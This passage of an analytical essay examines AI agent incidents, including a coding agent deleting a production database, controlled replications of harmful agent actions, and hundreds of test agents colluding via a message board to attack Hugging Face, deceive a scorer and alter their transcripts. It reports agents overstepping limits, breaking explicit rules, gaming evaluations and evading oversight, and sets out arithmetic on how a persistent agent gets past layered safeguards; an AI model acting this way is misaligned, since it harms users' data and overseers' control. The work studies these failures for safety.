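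Railway's repairs also don't show what the cause was. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, before the PocketOS incident. In the help-forum thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only deletions through the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API. It also wrote in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that it was separating backups from volumes, so that one deletion could not remove both. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still lists the old arrangement among its caveats.

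A 48-hour delay protects the data equally well whether the agent mistook a live volume for a staging one or knew the difference and went ahead. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Abdelwahab thinks the agent saw deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The two accounts are compatible, but neither comes from a test.

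Investigators could test the agent's explanation by replaying the run with one change, a reply from the API stating that the volume holds the live database. If the agent then usually stopped, it had probably been unaware of what it was deleting. Crane wants a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one by text message or email. This would protect customers better but reveal less about the cause, because it would stop the deletion whether or not the agent knew what it was deleting.

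### A fault behind working interlocks

A working safeguard can also hide a cause so well that nobody looks for it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the standard example, two radiation therapy machines from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. On the older Therac-20, a computer added convenience to hardware that could work safely without it. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start, reused some of the older software, and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

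Two of these accidents, both fatal, happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Most treatments there used X-rays, so the operator habitually typed "x", and when a patient needed electrons she went back and changed it to "e". If she made the correction quickly enough, one part of the program missed the change while another part acted on it. The machine could then be set up partly for X-rays and partly for electrons, and the software did not check for the mismatch. The first patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

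AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator went through her steps together until they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the problem and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. Since the centre acquired the machine, which it used for teaching, fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. Leveson and Turner recount how Borger noticed that new students edited the settings in unusual ways. He tried different editing sequences, found some that coincided with blown fuses, and traced both to the same software bug. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

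The Therac-20's interlocks worked for years, but their success was no evidence that the software behind them was sound. The machine's injury record would have revealed nothing wrong with the software, yet the bug became dangerous in a later machine that lacked the same protection. An agent that has never caused harm behind a good interlock may be in the same position. Its record shows that the agent and the interlock are safe together, but not what the agent would do without the interlock.

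The fault in the Therac machines was classical, because a software bug has no goal and does not look for a way around a fuse. The case is therefore no evidence that agent failures are goal-directed. It shows that a working safeguard can hide the nature of a fault, whatever kind of fault it is.

Records of when a safeguard activated can be better evidence of a fault than the number of injuries. The Therac-20's bug did not show up in its injury count, but it did show up in the pattern of blown fuses. That pattern helped Borger decide where to look, though he still had to experiment to identify the cause. For an AI agent, the equivalent record would include every command an interlock refused, what the agent was doing before, and what it tried afterwards.

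Confidence in a remedy can lead people to dismiss a failure that has already happened. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, modified its machines and claimed that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a modified Therac-25. The staff considered the trays that shape the beam, her chemotherapy and a heating pad she slept with as possible causes. According to the medical physicist's later report, they did not believe she had received an overdose, because AECL had added safety devices. AECL also told them that an overdose was impossible. They changed their minds more than a year later, after a second patient at the hospital received an overdose.

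Interlocks like the Therac-20's work because they are independent of the software they guard. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. One fault might then disable both the machine's normal controls and its protection. PocketOS's backups had the same weakness, since one command could remove them along with the data.

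### Remedies that act on one cause

Inferring a cause from a remedy's success, known as *ex juvantibus* reasoning, is sound when the remedy works for one cause and rarely for any other. For example, myasthenia gravis weakens the muscles by disrupting signals from the nerves. Doctors long tested for it by injecting edrophonium, which strengthens those signals for a few minutes. A rapid, short-lived return of strength was good evidence of the disease, because the drug does little for most other kinds of weakness. *Diagnosis using "test of treatment"* (2009) accepts such tests as a legitimate way to diagnose, but warns that a false response can lead to a wrong diagnosis. It recommends better measurements and more crossovers, in which a doctor gives a treatment, withdraws it and gives it again.

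This method works better on agents than on patients. A patient's illness changes from week to week, and the patient remembers the last dose. If investigators have saved the state of an agent's run, they can restart it from the same point many times, with and without the remedy. Anthropic did this when it replayed runs of Claude Mythos 5, adding evidence that the internet was real to correct a suspected false belief. The remedy failed, which revealed more about the cause than the success of an ordinary sandbox could have.

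A remedy that seems to target a specific cause may work for another reason. Lacasse and Leo report that in the antidepressant trials drug companies submitted to US regulators, placebos duplicated about 80% of the response to the drugs. Similarly, an extra message to an agent could work by interrupting a run of commands, whatever the message contains. Comparing the message with a neutral one of the same length tests for this. When Wang and colleagues did so, only the warning that named the hazard and its consequence prevented much of the harm.

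Even if a warning works better than a neutral message, the agent may have known about the hazard all along and stopped because the warning suggested that someone was watching. The illustrative calculation allowed for such cases by assuming that the message works 20% of the time when the agent already knew. If the true rate were 60%, a success would raise the probability that the agent had not known from 80% to only about 86%, instead of 95%. The strength of the inference therefore depends heavily on how often the remedy works when the suspected cause is absent, which people who cite successful repairs almost never know.

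Henrikson and colleagues could calculate that rate because they used blood tests and artery scans to identify which patients had heart disease, independently of how the patients responded to nitroglycerin. Investigators of agent incidents have no equivalent test. The agent's own explanation is unreliable, and its logs may not show whether it recognised the danger. But investigators can build the situation themselves, so that they know which causes are present.

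## What controlled replications of agent incidents show

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University built such situations for 96 reported incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, reconstructs an incident offline with made-up data, runs current models in it, and compares the outcome with that of a matched control that lacks only the suspected cause. The results bear on step 4, the claim that the recorded mishaps are classical failures, and they don't depend on whether any safeguard worked.

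### The reports and their causes

Language models did most of the collecting. They searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. This produced records of 253 incidents. The models corrected 76 of the records, could not confirm 7, and found 2 that contradicted their sources. One of the two was a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

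Wang and colleagues kept the 199 verified incidents that they could reproduce without training a model and in which the agent chose the action that caused the harm. Coding agents accounted for 67 of these, AI companies' own evaluations for 30, and the tools and extensions that agents install for 28. The most common cause was prompt injection (82 incidents), in which an agent obeys instructions planted in a web page, email or other untrusted text.

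Most of the prompt injections were demonstrations by security researchers. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in real use, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, file path or amount of money. In 21, the cause was "unchecked authority": the agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm.

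Wang and colleagues describe the 62 incidents without an attacker as cases in which an agent did its task and missed an ordinary hazard. This description fits the 44 incidents with a wrong target or unchecked authority well. It is a worse fit for the 7 in which an agent broke an explicit rule and the 10 that they class as "goal overreach", in which an agent left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox. A failure is therefore not classical just because no attacker was involved.

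The mix of causes also depends heavily on the setting. Of the 27 cases of goal overreach among the 199 incidents, only 1 comes from coding agents, while 21 come from AI companies' evaluations, which contain few incidents of any other kind. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 cases with a wrong target. A study limited to either setting would therefore misrepresent how common goal overreach is overall. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the share of their 487 records involving actual harm reflects how they put the collection together, not the risk of using agents.

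### Rebuilding an incident

Wang and colleagues treat each report as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, a harmful action and the resulting harm. In their version of the Replit deletion, the task is to repair a broken search in a demo application, and the environment is a repository under a code freeze. The hazard is a test suite connected to live data. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair, the tests recreate a table and wipe 1,206 records.

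The size of the hazard's effect on a model *M* is the difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here *h* is the harm, *H* the hazard and ¬*H* its absence. *Do* means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing companies that happen to have it with companies that don't. If a model did harm in 6 of 10 sessions with the hazard and in none without it, the estimate of τ would be 0.6.

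Each replication had to meet five conditions. A scripted reckless agent had to be able to cause the harm when the hazard was present, and the harm had to be impossible for any agent to cause in the control version. The two versions had to be identical except for the hazard. An ordinary way of doing the task had to lead to the hazard, and the builders were not allowed to add any rule, pressure or hint that was not in the incident report.

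The builders had to fill gaps in the incident reports. Lemkin's agent said a database command caused the deletion, while the agent in the replication does the damage by running tests. The replication therefore shows whether a shared database is dangerous for an agent under a code freeze, but it can't establish what happened in Lemkin's session.

The team made 108 replications and ran each of five models three times in each version. They used code to check for harm in the files, database rows, payments or messages left at the end, so an agent's false report of success could not affect the count. With the hazard present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 18% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. In the controls, no model did harm in more than 1% of sessions.

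Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models did harm in 57 of them, or 53%. When the team retried the other 51, older or weaker models did harm in 23 without any changes to the setup, and another 16 produced the harm after the builders gave the agent more turns, restored a missing product detail or removed something that wasn't in the incident report. The 89% therefore includes many mistakes that current models didn't make under the original conditions.

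Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. In the Replit replication, the five models wiped the records in about half of their combined sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 further attempts.

### What the control takes away

The builders designed the controls so that no behaviour could cause the harm, which almost guarantees a rate near zero. The contrast between 18% to 33% and at most 1% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that agents run into hazards by accident.

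An agent that set out to destroy the records in the Replit replication would succeed in every session with the hazard and fail in every control session, because the control gives it no way to reach the live data. Its τ would be 1, the highest possible value. The scripted reckless agent that the builders used to check each replication has the same pattern. An ignorant, careless or malicious agent can therefore produce a large difference between the two versions.

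The comparison shows that the hazard was necessary for the harm, and that current models reach such hazards fairly often while doing ordinary work. A company deciding where to keep its production passwords should know this. Wang and colleagues needed a different kind of experiment to learn why the agent acted as it did.

### Changing one element at a time

The experimenters retested each model on between 7 and 11 replications in which it had done harm in at least two of its three sessions. Most of these replications involved no attacker. This time the experimenters kept the hazard in place and changed one other element, such as the wording of the task or the text the agent saw after using a tool. If the change added text, they compared it with a neutral note of the same length.

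| Change to the replication | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe way to do the task available | 67% to 100% |
| Safe way available and named in the task | 17% to 60% |

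The experimenters could test a restated rule or a safe alternative only in replications that had one, so the rows do not all cover the same cases.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest. A note that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm to 1 session in 40. The neutral note had almost no effect, so the content of the warning must have made the difference. When the note stated the hazard but left out the consequence, the model still did harm in 58% of sessions. It apparently had the relevant fact but often failed to infer the consequence, which is an error of reasoning and so a classical cause. But a stated consequence might also work as a hint that the user would disapprove.

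Missing information can't fully explain the harm done by the other four models. The full warning helped each of them, but one still did harm in 62% of sessions with the danger spelled out after every tool output.

Agents that went on doing harm after a reminder of the rule were not necessarily disregarding it. An agent told twice not to change live data will still run the tests if it doesn't realise that running them changes the data.

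In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in an experiment at Tencent's Zhuque Lab. Their agents did simulated office and engineering jobs that always had a permitted solution. Partway through, the software replaced the agent's history with a summary, as many products do when a conversation gets long. The summary kept the limits on the agent's authority in some runs and omitted them in others. When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 9% of runs with the limits intact and in 55% of runs without them. In ten other kinds of job, restoring the limits reduced the violation rate from 62% to zero.

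These agents had lost the rule, for instance that they must wait for a named person's approval, and it plainly applied to the action they were about to take. Wang's agents had the rule but did not connect it with what they were about to do. In both experiments, supplying the missing information helped, but supplying something else did not. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the statement raised the rate at which Claude Code overstepped from zero to 17.1%.

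When Wang and colleagues removed pressure from the task, harm fell most for the two OpenAI models, to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. An agent's drive to finish may contribute to the harm, but harm may also have fallen because a less hurried agent looks around more before it acts. Ying and colleagues found a smaller effect. In runs where the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available, urgency raised violations from 49% to 61%, though they fell slightly for one of the five models.

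### Replaying the harmful step

These changes show what tends to matter in a replication, but two harmful sessions in the same replication can have different causes. Wang and colleagues therefore took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They repeated this with one edit at a time, such as removing the user's request for the step, adding a warning or restating the rule. The unedited repetitions matter because models are partly random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a formal treatment of such experiments, uses unedited repetitions as the baseline for measuring how much an outcome depends on a given step.

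In 118 of the 208 sessions, at least one edit removed the harm, and in 62 of those, more than one edit did. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step or pressed for it (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 sessions). One or both applied in 94 of the 118. A badly specified task and missing information are classical causes, and Wang and colleagues identified them without reference to any safeguard. In 32 sessions, repeating the rule in the user's message was enough to remove the harm.

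In another 42 sessions, the model chose the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit stopped it, not even a warning placed right before the decision. Wang and colleagues call this "saw the hazard, acted anyway". A further 14 sessions were slips that the model seldom repeated. The remaining 34 fit none of these descriptions.

An edit counted as successful only if the rate of harm fell by at least half and the 95% confidence intervals before and after the edit did not overlap. With only five repeats on each side, this required harm to fall from five out of five to none, so the 118 sessions are a conservative count. By the same standard, a warning that reduced harm from five repeats to one would count as a failure, so some of the 42 agents may have responded to the warning more than their label indicates.

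Even allowing for this, the 42 sessions are hard to explain by missing information, because the warning supplied it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 37 of them. These two models also most often obeyed instructions planted in untrusted text, which suggests that they don't simply ignore what their tools return. They may act on instructions but treat warnings as background.

Other evidence also indicates that a model can recognise a harm without avoiding it. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen. The tasks came in pairs that were identical except for a fact that made one of them harmful. Agents without a written reasoning step failed to mention this fact in 98.8% of harmful runs. When the step was included, some agents stated the conflict and then confirmed the action anyway.

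In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, tool output had already revealed the hazard, but the agent never named it before acting. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. This is only modest evidence that the agents had overlooked the danger, because what a model writes is an imperfect guide to what drives its choices.

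By the three-question test, the 42 agents had information about the harm and acted anyway. Nothing blocked them, so the third question, whether they would reroute if blocked, remains unanswered. Their behaviour is consistent with either pursuing the task regardless of the harm or poorly understanding the warning.

### Agents with an impossible task

One experiment did put an obstacle in the agents' way. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents first coordinated through a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues recreated this step with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, each in its own container. Half could not finish their task because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in a configuration file mentioned a shared message board.

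Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it on the board, the first 62 seconds after the run began. When the same line mentioned a read-only copy of some files instead, none of 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running. The requests were resourceful, since nobody had told the agents not to use the board. But in another version the prompt forbade messages to other workers, and 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

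This is the clearest goal-directed behaviour in the study. The agents met an obstacle, knew that a rule forbade one way around it, and took that way. The rule's effect can't be isolated, because the runs that included it also included a sentence about scoring that the original report lacks. The behaviour was harmless, since none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board and so no key was transferred. The experimenters did not attempt to recreate the escape that followed at OpenAI.

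### Defences taken from the reports

About half of the replications also ran with defences that the original reports or the companies' fixes had suggested. The two that worked best were requiring a simulated user to approve risky actions and tracking where data came from so that private data could not go to an outsider. The models did no harm in 135 sessions with user approval or in 141 sessions with data tracking.

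Requiring confirmation can reduce the share of tasks an agent finishes. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when it needed approval, against 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, perhaps because it stopped at the request for approval or because the user refused a step the task required. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. The sessions with and without confirmation come from different replications, so neither result precisely measures the effect of confirmation. The simulated user was also better at checking than most real users, since it approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired.

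Checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions, limited credentials and spending caps, did nearly as well at first. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (4%). The experimenters then wrote variants in which the same harmful action took a form that the check did not cover, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, harm rose from 5 of 144 sessions (3%) to 30 of 69 (43%).

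These figures cover different sets of cases, because the team wrote variants for only 25 of the 62 replications with defences. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Even if all five of DeepSeek's harmful sessions under the original checks came from replications that later received variants, five is far fewer than 30. Data tracking did much better, with harm in 3 of 62 sessions under the variants. Confirmation's perfect record comes from an easier test, because it had no variants.

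In all these variants, the experimenters changed the form of the action, and the agent then did what the new setup encouraged. The results show that many checks detect a harmful act only in a particular form, but they don't show how often an agent would look for another form on its own.

### How much the study supports a classical reading

For many recorded incidents, the classical reading now has support that step 3 could not provide, from experiments that changed only the suspected cause. Of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed, 94 had a clear classical cause, 42 were sessions in which a warning did not help, and the rest had other causes or none that the edits revealed. Classical causes therefore account for most of the sessions with a known cause, but less than half of all the harmful sessions.

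How far this applies to the original incidents depends partly on how well other language models labelled their causes. Two models worked from summaries of the reports, and a third settled their disagreements over 134 incidents. One of the human authors read a random sample of 30 and agreed with every cause. When a model labelled the 72 real-world incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same cause in 55. The labels partly repeat the judgement of whoever wrote the report, because a summary that calls an event a mistaken deletion will probably be labelled "wrong target", whatever the agent was doing.

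Models also built the replications. To check them, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records alone. The overall rates of harm were almost the same, 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33, but 5 of the 11 incidents repeated in one set and not the other. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

Commercial products may do better than the rates suggest. The team ran OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code through ten replications of destructive actions, and each did harm in only one. In that replication, the user's files were stored online and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders, confirmed that the copies matched, and deleted the originals. This happened in every session because the user's own check could not detect the problem, which makes the failure clearly classical. In the Replit replication,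 both products stopped and asked for permission.

Newer models also seem to make fewer of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. As accidents become rarer, the current mix of causes becomes a poorer basis for step 5.

The greatest limit on what the study can show about goal-directed failure is one of its quality rules. A replication passed review only if an agent doing its task in the normal way would reach the hazard. The rule makes sense for accidents, since a hazard that ordinary work never reaches would test very little. But in a goal-directed failure, the agent often meets an obstacle and then departs from the normal way of doing its task. Because the rule selects cases in which ordinary work leads to harm, many of the agents in the study will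 naturally have caused harm that way.

The nine replications of goal overreach produced harm in 21% to 45% of sessions, at least as often as those with a wrong target. But 12 of the 108 replications never reproduced the incident with any model. In three of these, an agent under evaluation had originally broken out of its assigned environment, but the rebuilt task gave the agent no reason to take the decisive step, such as contacting a machine outside the evaluation. Seven others were deletions or cloud operations, including a version of Amazon's Kiro incident, for which the reports contained too little detail about what had led up to the command.

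An escape that a replication fails to reproduce was not necessarily an accident. The agent's reason for it may have developed over a long session that no public report describes. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. A language model graded the cases for METR and classified 25 as involving both overreach and deception. In incidents of this kind, the task is least likely to lead naturally to the harm.

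Investigators who have the original environment can also study these cases by changing one element at a time. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which the model Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down. When the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance disappeared, so the apparent self-preservation came from an ambiguous instruction. In Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, correcting the model's apparent false belief did not make it stop.

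Both investigations started from the actual test or run, whereas Wang and colleagues had only public reports, and their sessions were capped at 10 to 26 turns. Anthropic says that its research model, unable to reach its assigned target, scanned roughly 9,000 others before it broke into a real company's system. A model has little room for such a search in a short session where ordinary work leads straight to the hazard.

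## Safeguards built for accidents against agents that pursue a goal

The good record of conventional safeguards comes mostly from their use against accidents. Step 5 of the argument assumes that they will work as well against more capable agents, including any that look for another way to reach their goal when a safeguard stops them. Engineers in computer security and fault-tolerant computing have long had to design for both situations, and they do not treat success in one as evidence of success in the other.

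### Random failure and the worst case

In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham contrast two kinds of unreliable machine. Murphy's computer goes wrong by accident, while Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their example of Satan's computer is a network controlled by an opponent who can change messages at will.

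Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish who they are talking to. A protocol may have only two to five messages, so it looks easy to get right. Needham had co-designed a well-known one in 1978, and it took 17 years for another researcher to notice that an attacker could relay messages between two honest users and pass himself off as one of them. Anderson and Needham compare this with a trick for postal chess, in which a weak player takes on two grandmasters at once and sends each one's moves to the other. Adding the users' names to the messages was enough to fix the flaw.

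Ordinary faults would probably never have exposed this flaw. A lost or garbled message makes the exchange fail, whereas the attack needs a particular series of valid messages that nobody is likely to send by accident. A protocol could therefore work for years despite crashes and bad connections and still fail the first time an opponent looked for the flaw.

Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from programming Satan's computer, where an adversary chooses the faults, would also help people program Murphy's, where faults are random. This is reasonable, because a design that survives the worst case should also survive most random ones. The five-step argument needs the opposite inference, that a design that survives random cases will also survive the worst one.

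Fault-tolerant computing quantifies the difference. Suppose several machines keep copies of the same records and must agree on each change. A crashed machine stops answering. If messages can be delayed, the other machines can't distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one, so they typically go ahead once a majority has agreed. To survive *f* crashes, the system needs 2*f* + 1 machines, so that the *f* + 1 still running form a majority.

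A machine that misbehaves arbitrarily is harder to tolerate, because it may send different messages to different machines. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that reaching agreement despite *f* such machines takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total, unless the machines can sign their messages. In their illustration, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. If a lieutenant is ordered to attack and his colleague reports an order to retreat, he can't tell whether the commander or the colleague is lying. With a fourth general, the loyal ones can compare enough reports to agree.

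Three machines can thus survive one crash, but surviving one arbitrary fault takes four. For ten faults, the numbers are 21 and 31.

The two formulas rest on somewhat different assumptions. The 1982 proof assumes that messages arrive intact and on time, and that each receiver knows who sent them. In that setting, unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3*f* + 1 machines, because a lieutenant can show the order he received. If messages always arrive within a known time, surviving crashes also takes fewer than 2*f* + 1 machines. Arbitrary faults can be accidental, since a damaged machine can also send conflicting messages.

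The result shows that protection depends on the kind of fault as well as the number of faults. A group of three machines might survive every crash of a single machine for ten years, but this record would not be evidence that the group could survive one machine that sends conflicting messages. Neither formula gives the number of safeguards an AI agent needs, because both apply to machines voting on a database.

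### How searching changes the odds

A simple model shows how much a search can matter. Suppose an agent could take 1,000 routes to a harmful result, and safeguards cover all but one. An agent that strays onto a route at random finds the gap 0.1% of the time. If an agent makes *n* independent tries, each with a probability *p* of finding the gap, its chance of finding it at least once is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

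Suppose a safeguard blocks 999 of 1,000 equally likely routes. An agent that picks routes at random has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries. Random picks include repeats, so an agent that crossed off each failed route would do better and be certain to find the gap by its thousandth try. Engineers who had seen the safeguard stop 99.9% of stray actions would badly overestimate how well the same safeguard would stop a persistent agent, even though their figure is right for accidents.

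Several agents can share the search. If 1,200 agents each tried once, the chance that at least one found the gap would be about 70%. If they could also communicate, they could all use the gap once one of them found it.

Layers of protection lose even more of their value. Safety engineers add independent layers because the chance of passing all of them by accident is tiny. If two layers each fail 1% of the time, a random event gets through both once in 10,000 times. But an agent may be able to keep its progress, for example by saving a password it has found behind the first layer. It then needs an average of about 100 tries for each layer, or about 200 in total.

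| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that a random event passes them all | Average number of tries for an agent that keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 |

Each new layer makes an accident a hundred times less likely, but this agent needs only another 100 tries to get past it. If the agent had to start again from the first layer after every failure, two layers would take it 10,000 tries on average. Wiping an agent's environment between attempts can therefore protect more than adding another layer, if the agent hasn't stored its progress somewhere else.

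Someone defending step 3 could adapt the first calculation to support it. If every goal-directed agent made 1,000 tries at a sandbox with one gap in 1,000 routes, a sandbox that held would raise the illustrative 80% probability of a classical failure to about 92%. But the investigator has to know that the agents would have tried that often and that there was a gap, and most incident reports contain neither fact.

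### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A barrier with no gap holds against both accidents and an agent searching for a way through, because repeated attempts can't succeed if each has zero chance of success. Replit's agent can't delete a live database that it has no means of changing, however many commands it runs. This is a good reason to prefer removing access over checking each action. But it is hard to know that no gap exists, because a system with a few obscure gaps can also run for a long time without accidents.

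An agent may also never search, because it stops at the first refusal, runs out of time, or gets stuck repeating one failed idea. A safeguard's record with accidents is a fair guide to how it will handle these agents, and the model's even odds overstate the risk from them. The same odds understate the risk from more capable agents, which may need far fewer tries than the model suggests because they can try the likeliest routes first.

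Failed attempts can also alert people to an agent. If each one had a 5% chance of leading someone to stop the run, an agent searching 1,000 possibilities for a single gap would find it only about 2% of the time. Alarms and account lockouts, which are also conventional safeguards, work against such a search because it produces so many failures, but they do little about an accident in which the first command succeeds.

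Finally, in a very large system, even rare accidents can happen often without any agent searching for a weakness. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs about three million sandboxes a day in a single unit of its system. At that rate, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per sandbox would happen about three times a day. A breach in such a system therefore does not by itself show that an agent was searching. Investigators need to know whether one agent, or several in contact with each other, made many connected attempts.

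### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 made such attempts for days. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

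OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those that joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. On 8 July, an agent given one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for installing software, and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had gone on to attack Hugging Face.

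Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by a forbidden method, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI had not set up this transcript check, and the agents could have just submitted the flag.

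Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. They used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as seeking the scorer and roughly 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

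The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this and then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Searches of 10 to 30 transcripts found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

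A few agents held back in some way. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, although it kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get around security, and the agent obeyed. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

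### How the agents kept their progress

The way the agents were organised affects the calculation about layers of safeguards. An agent normally loses what it has learned when its run ends, which happens when it finishes its task or uses up its budget. But the message board kept the results after the agents that produced them had stopped.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then helped direct hundreds of agents, and during its active periods it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. The next morning, another of that agent's discoveries drew hundreds of agents into the attack.

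Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs, sometimes after others pressured them. Early in the week, one such agent announced a test and never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat it. A lone agent could not have learned anything from an experiment that ended its run.

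The agents also worked on altering their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they succeeded in small tests, mainly in the hope of fooling the scorer, but the investigators found no case of an agent rewriting its earlier history. A log is a conventional safeguard, and its designers usually assume that whatever went wrong will not also change the log. That assumption is sound for a disk fault, but it failed here on a small scale.

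Agents in the collective misjudged when their environments would reset, broke their own rules for coordination, and at one point posted under each other's names by mistake. They never found a general way past the scorer during the week that METR studied.

### Two readings of the attack

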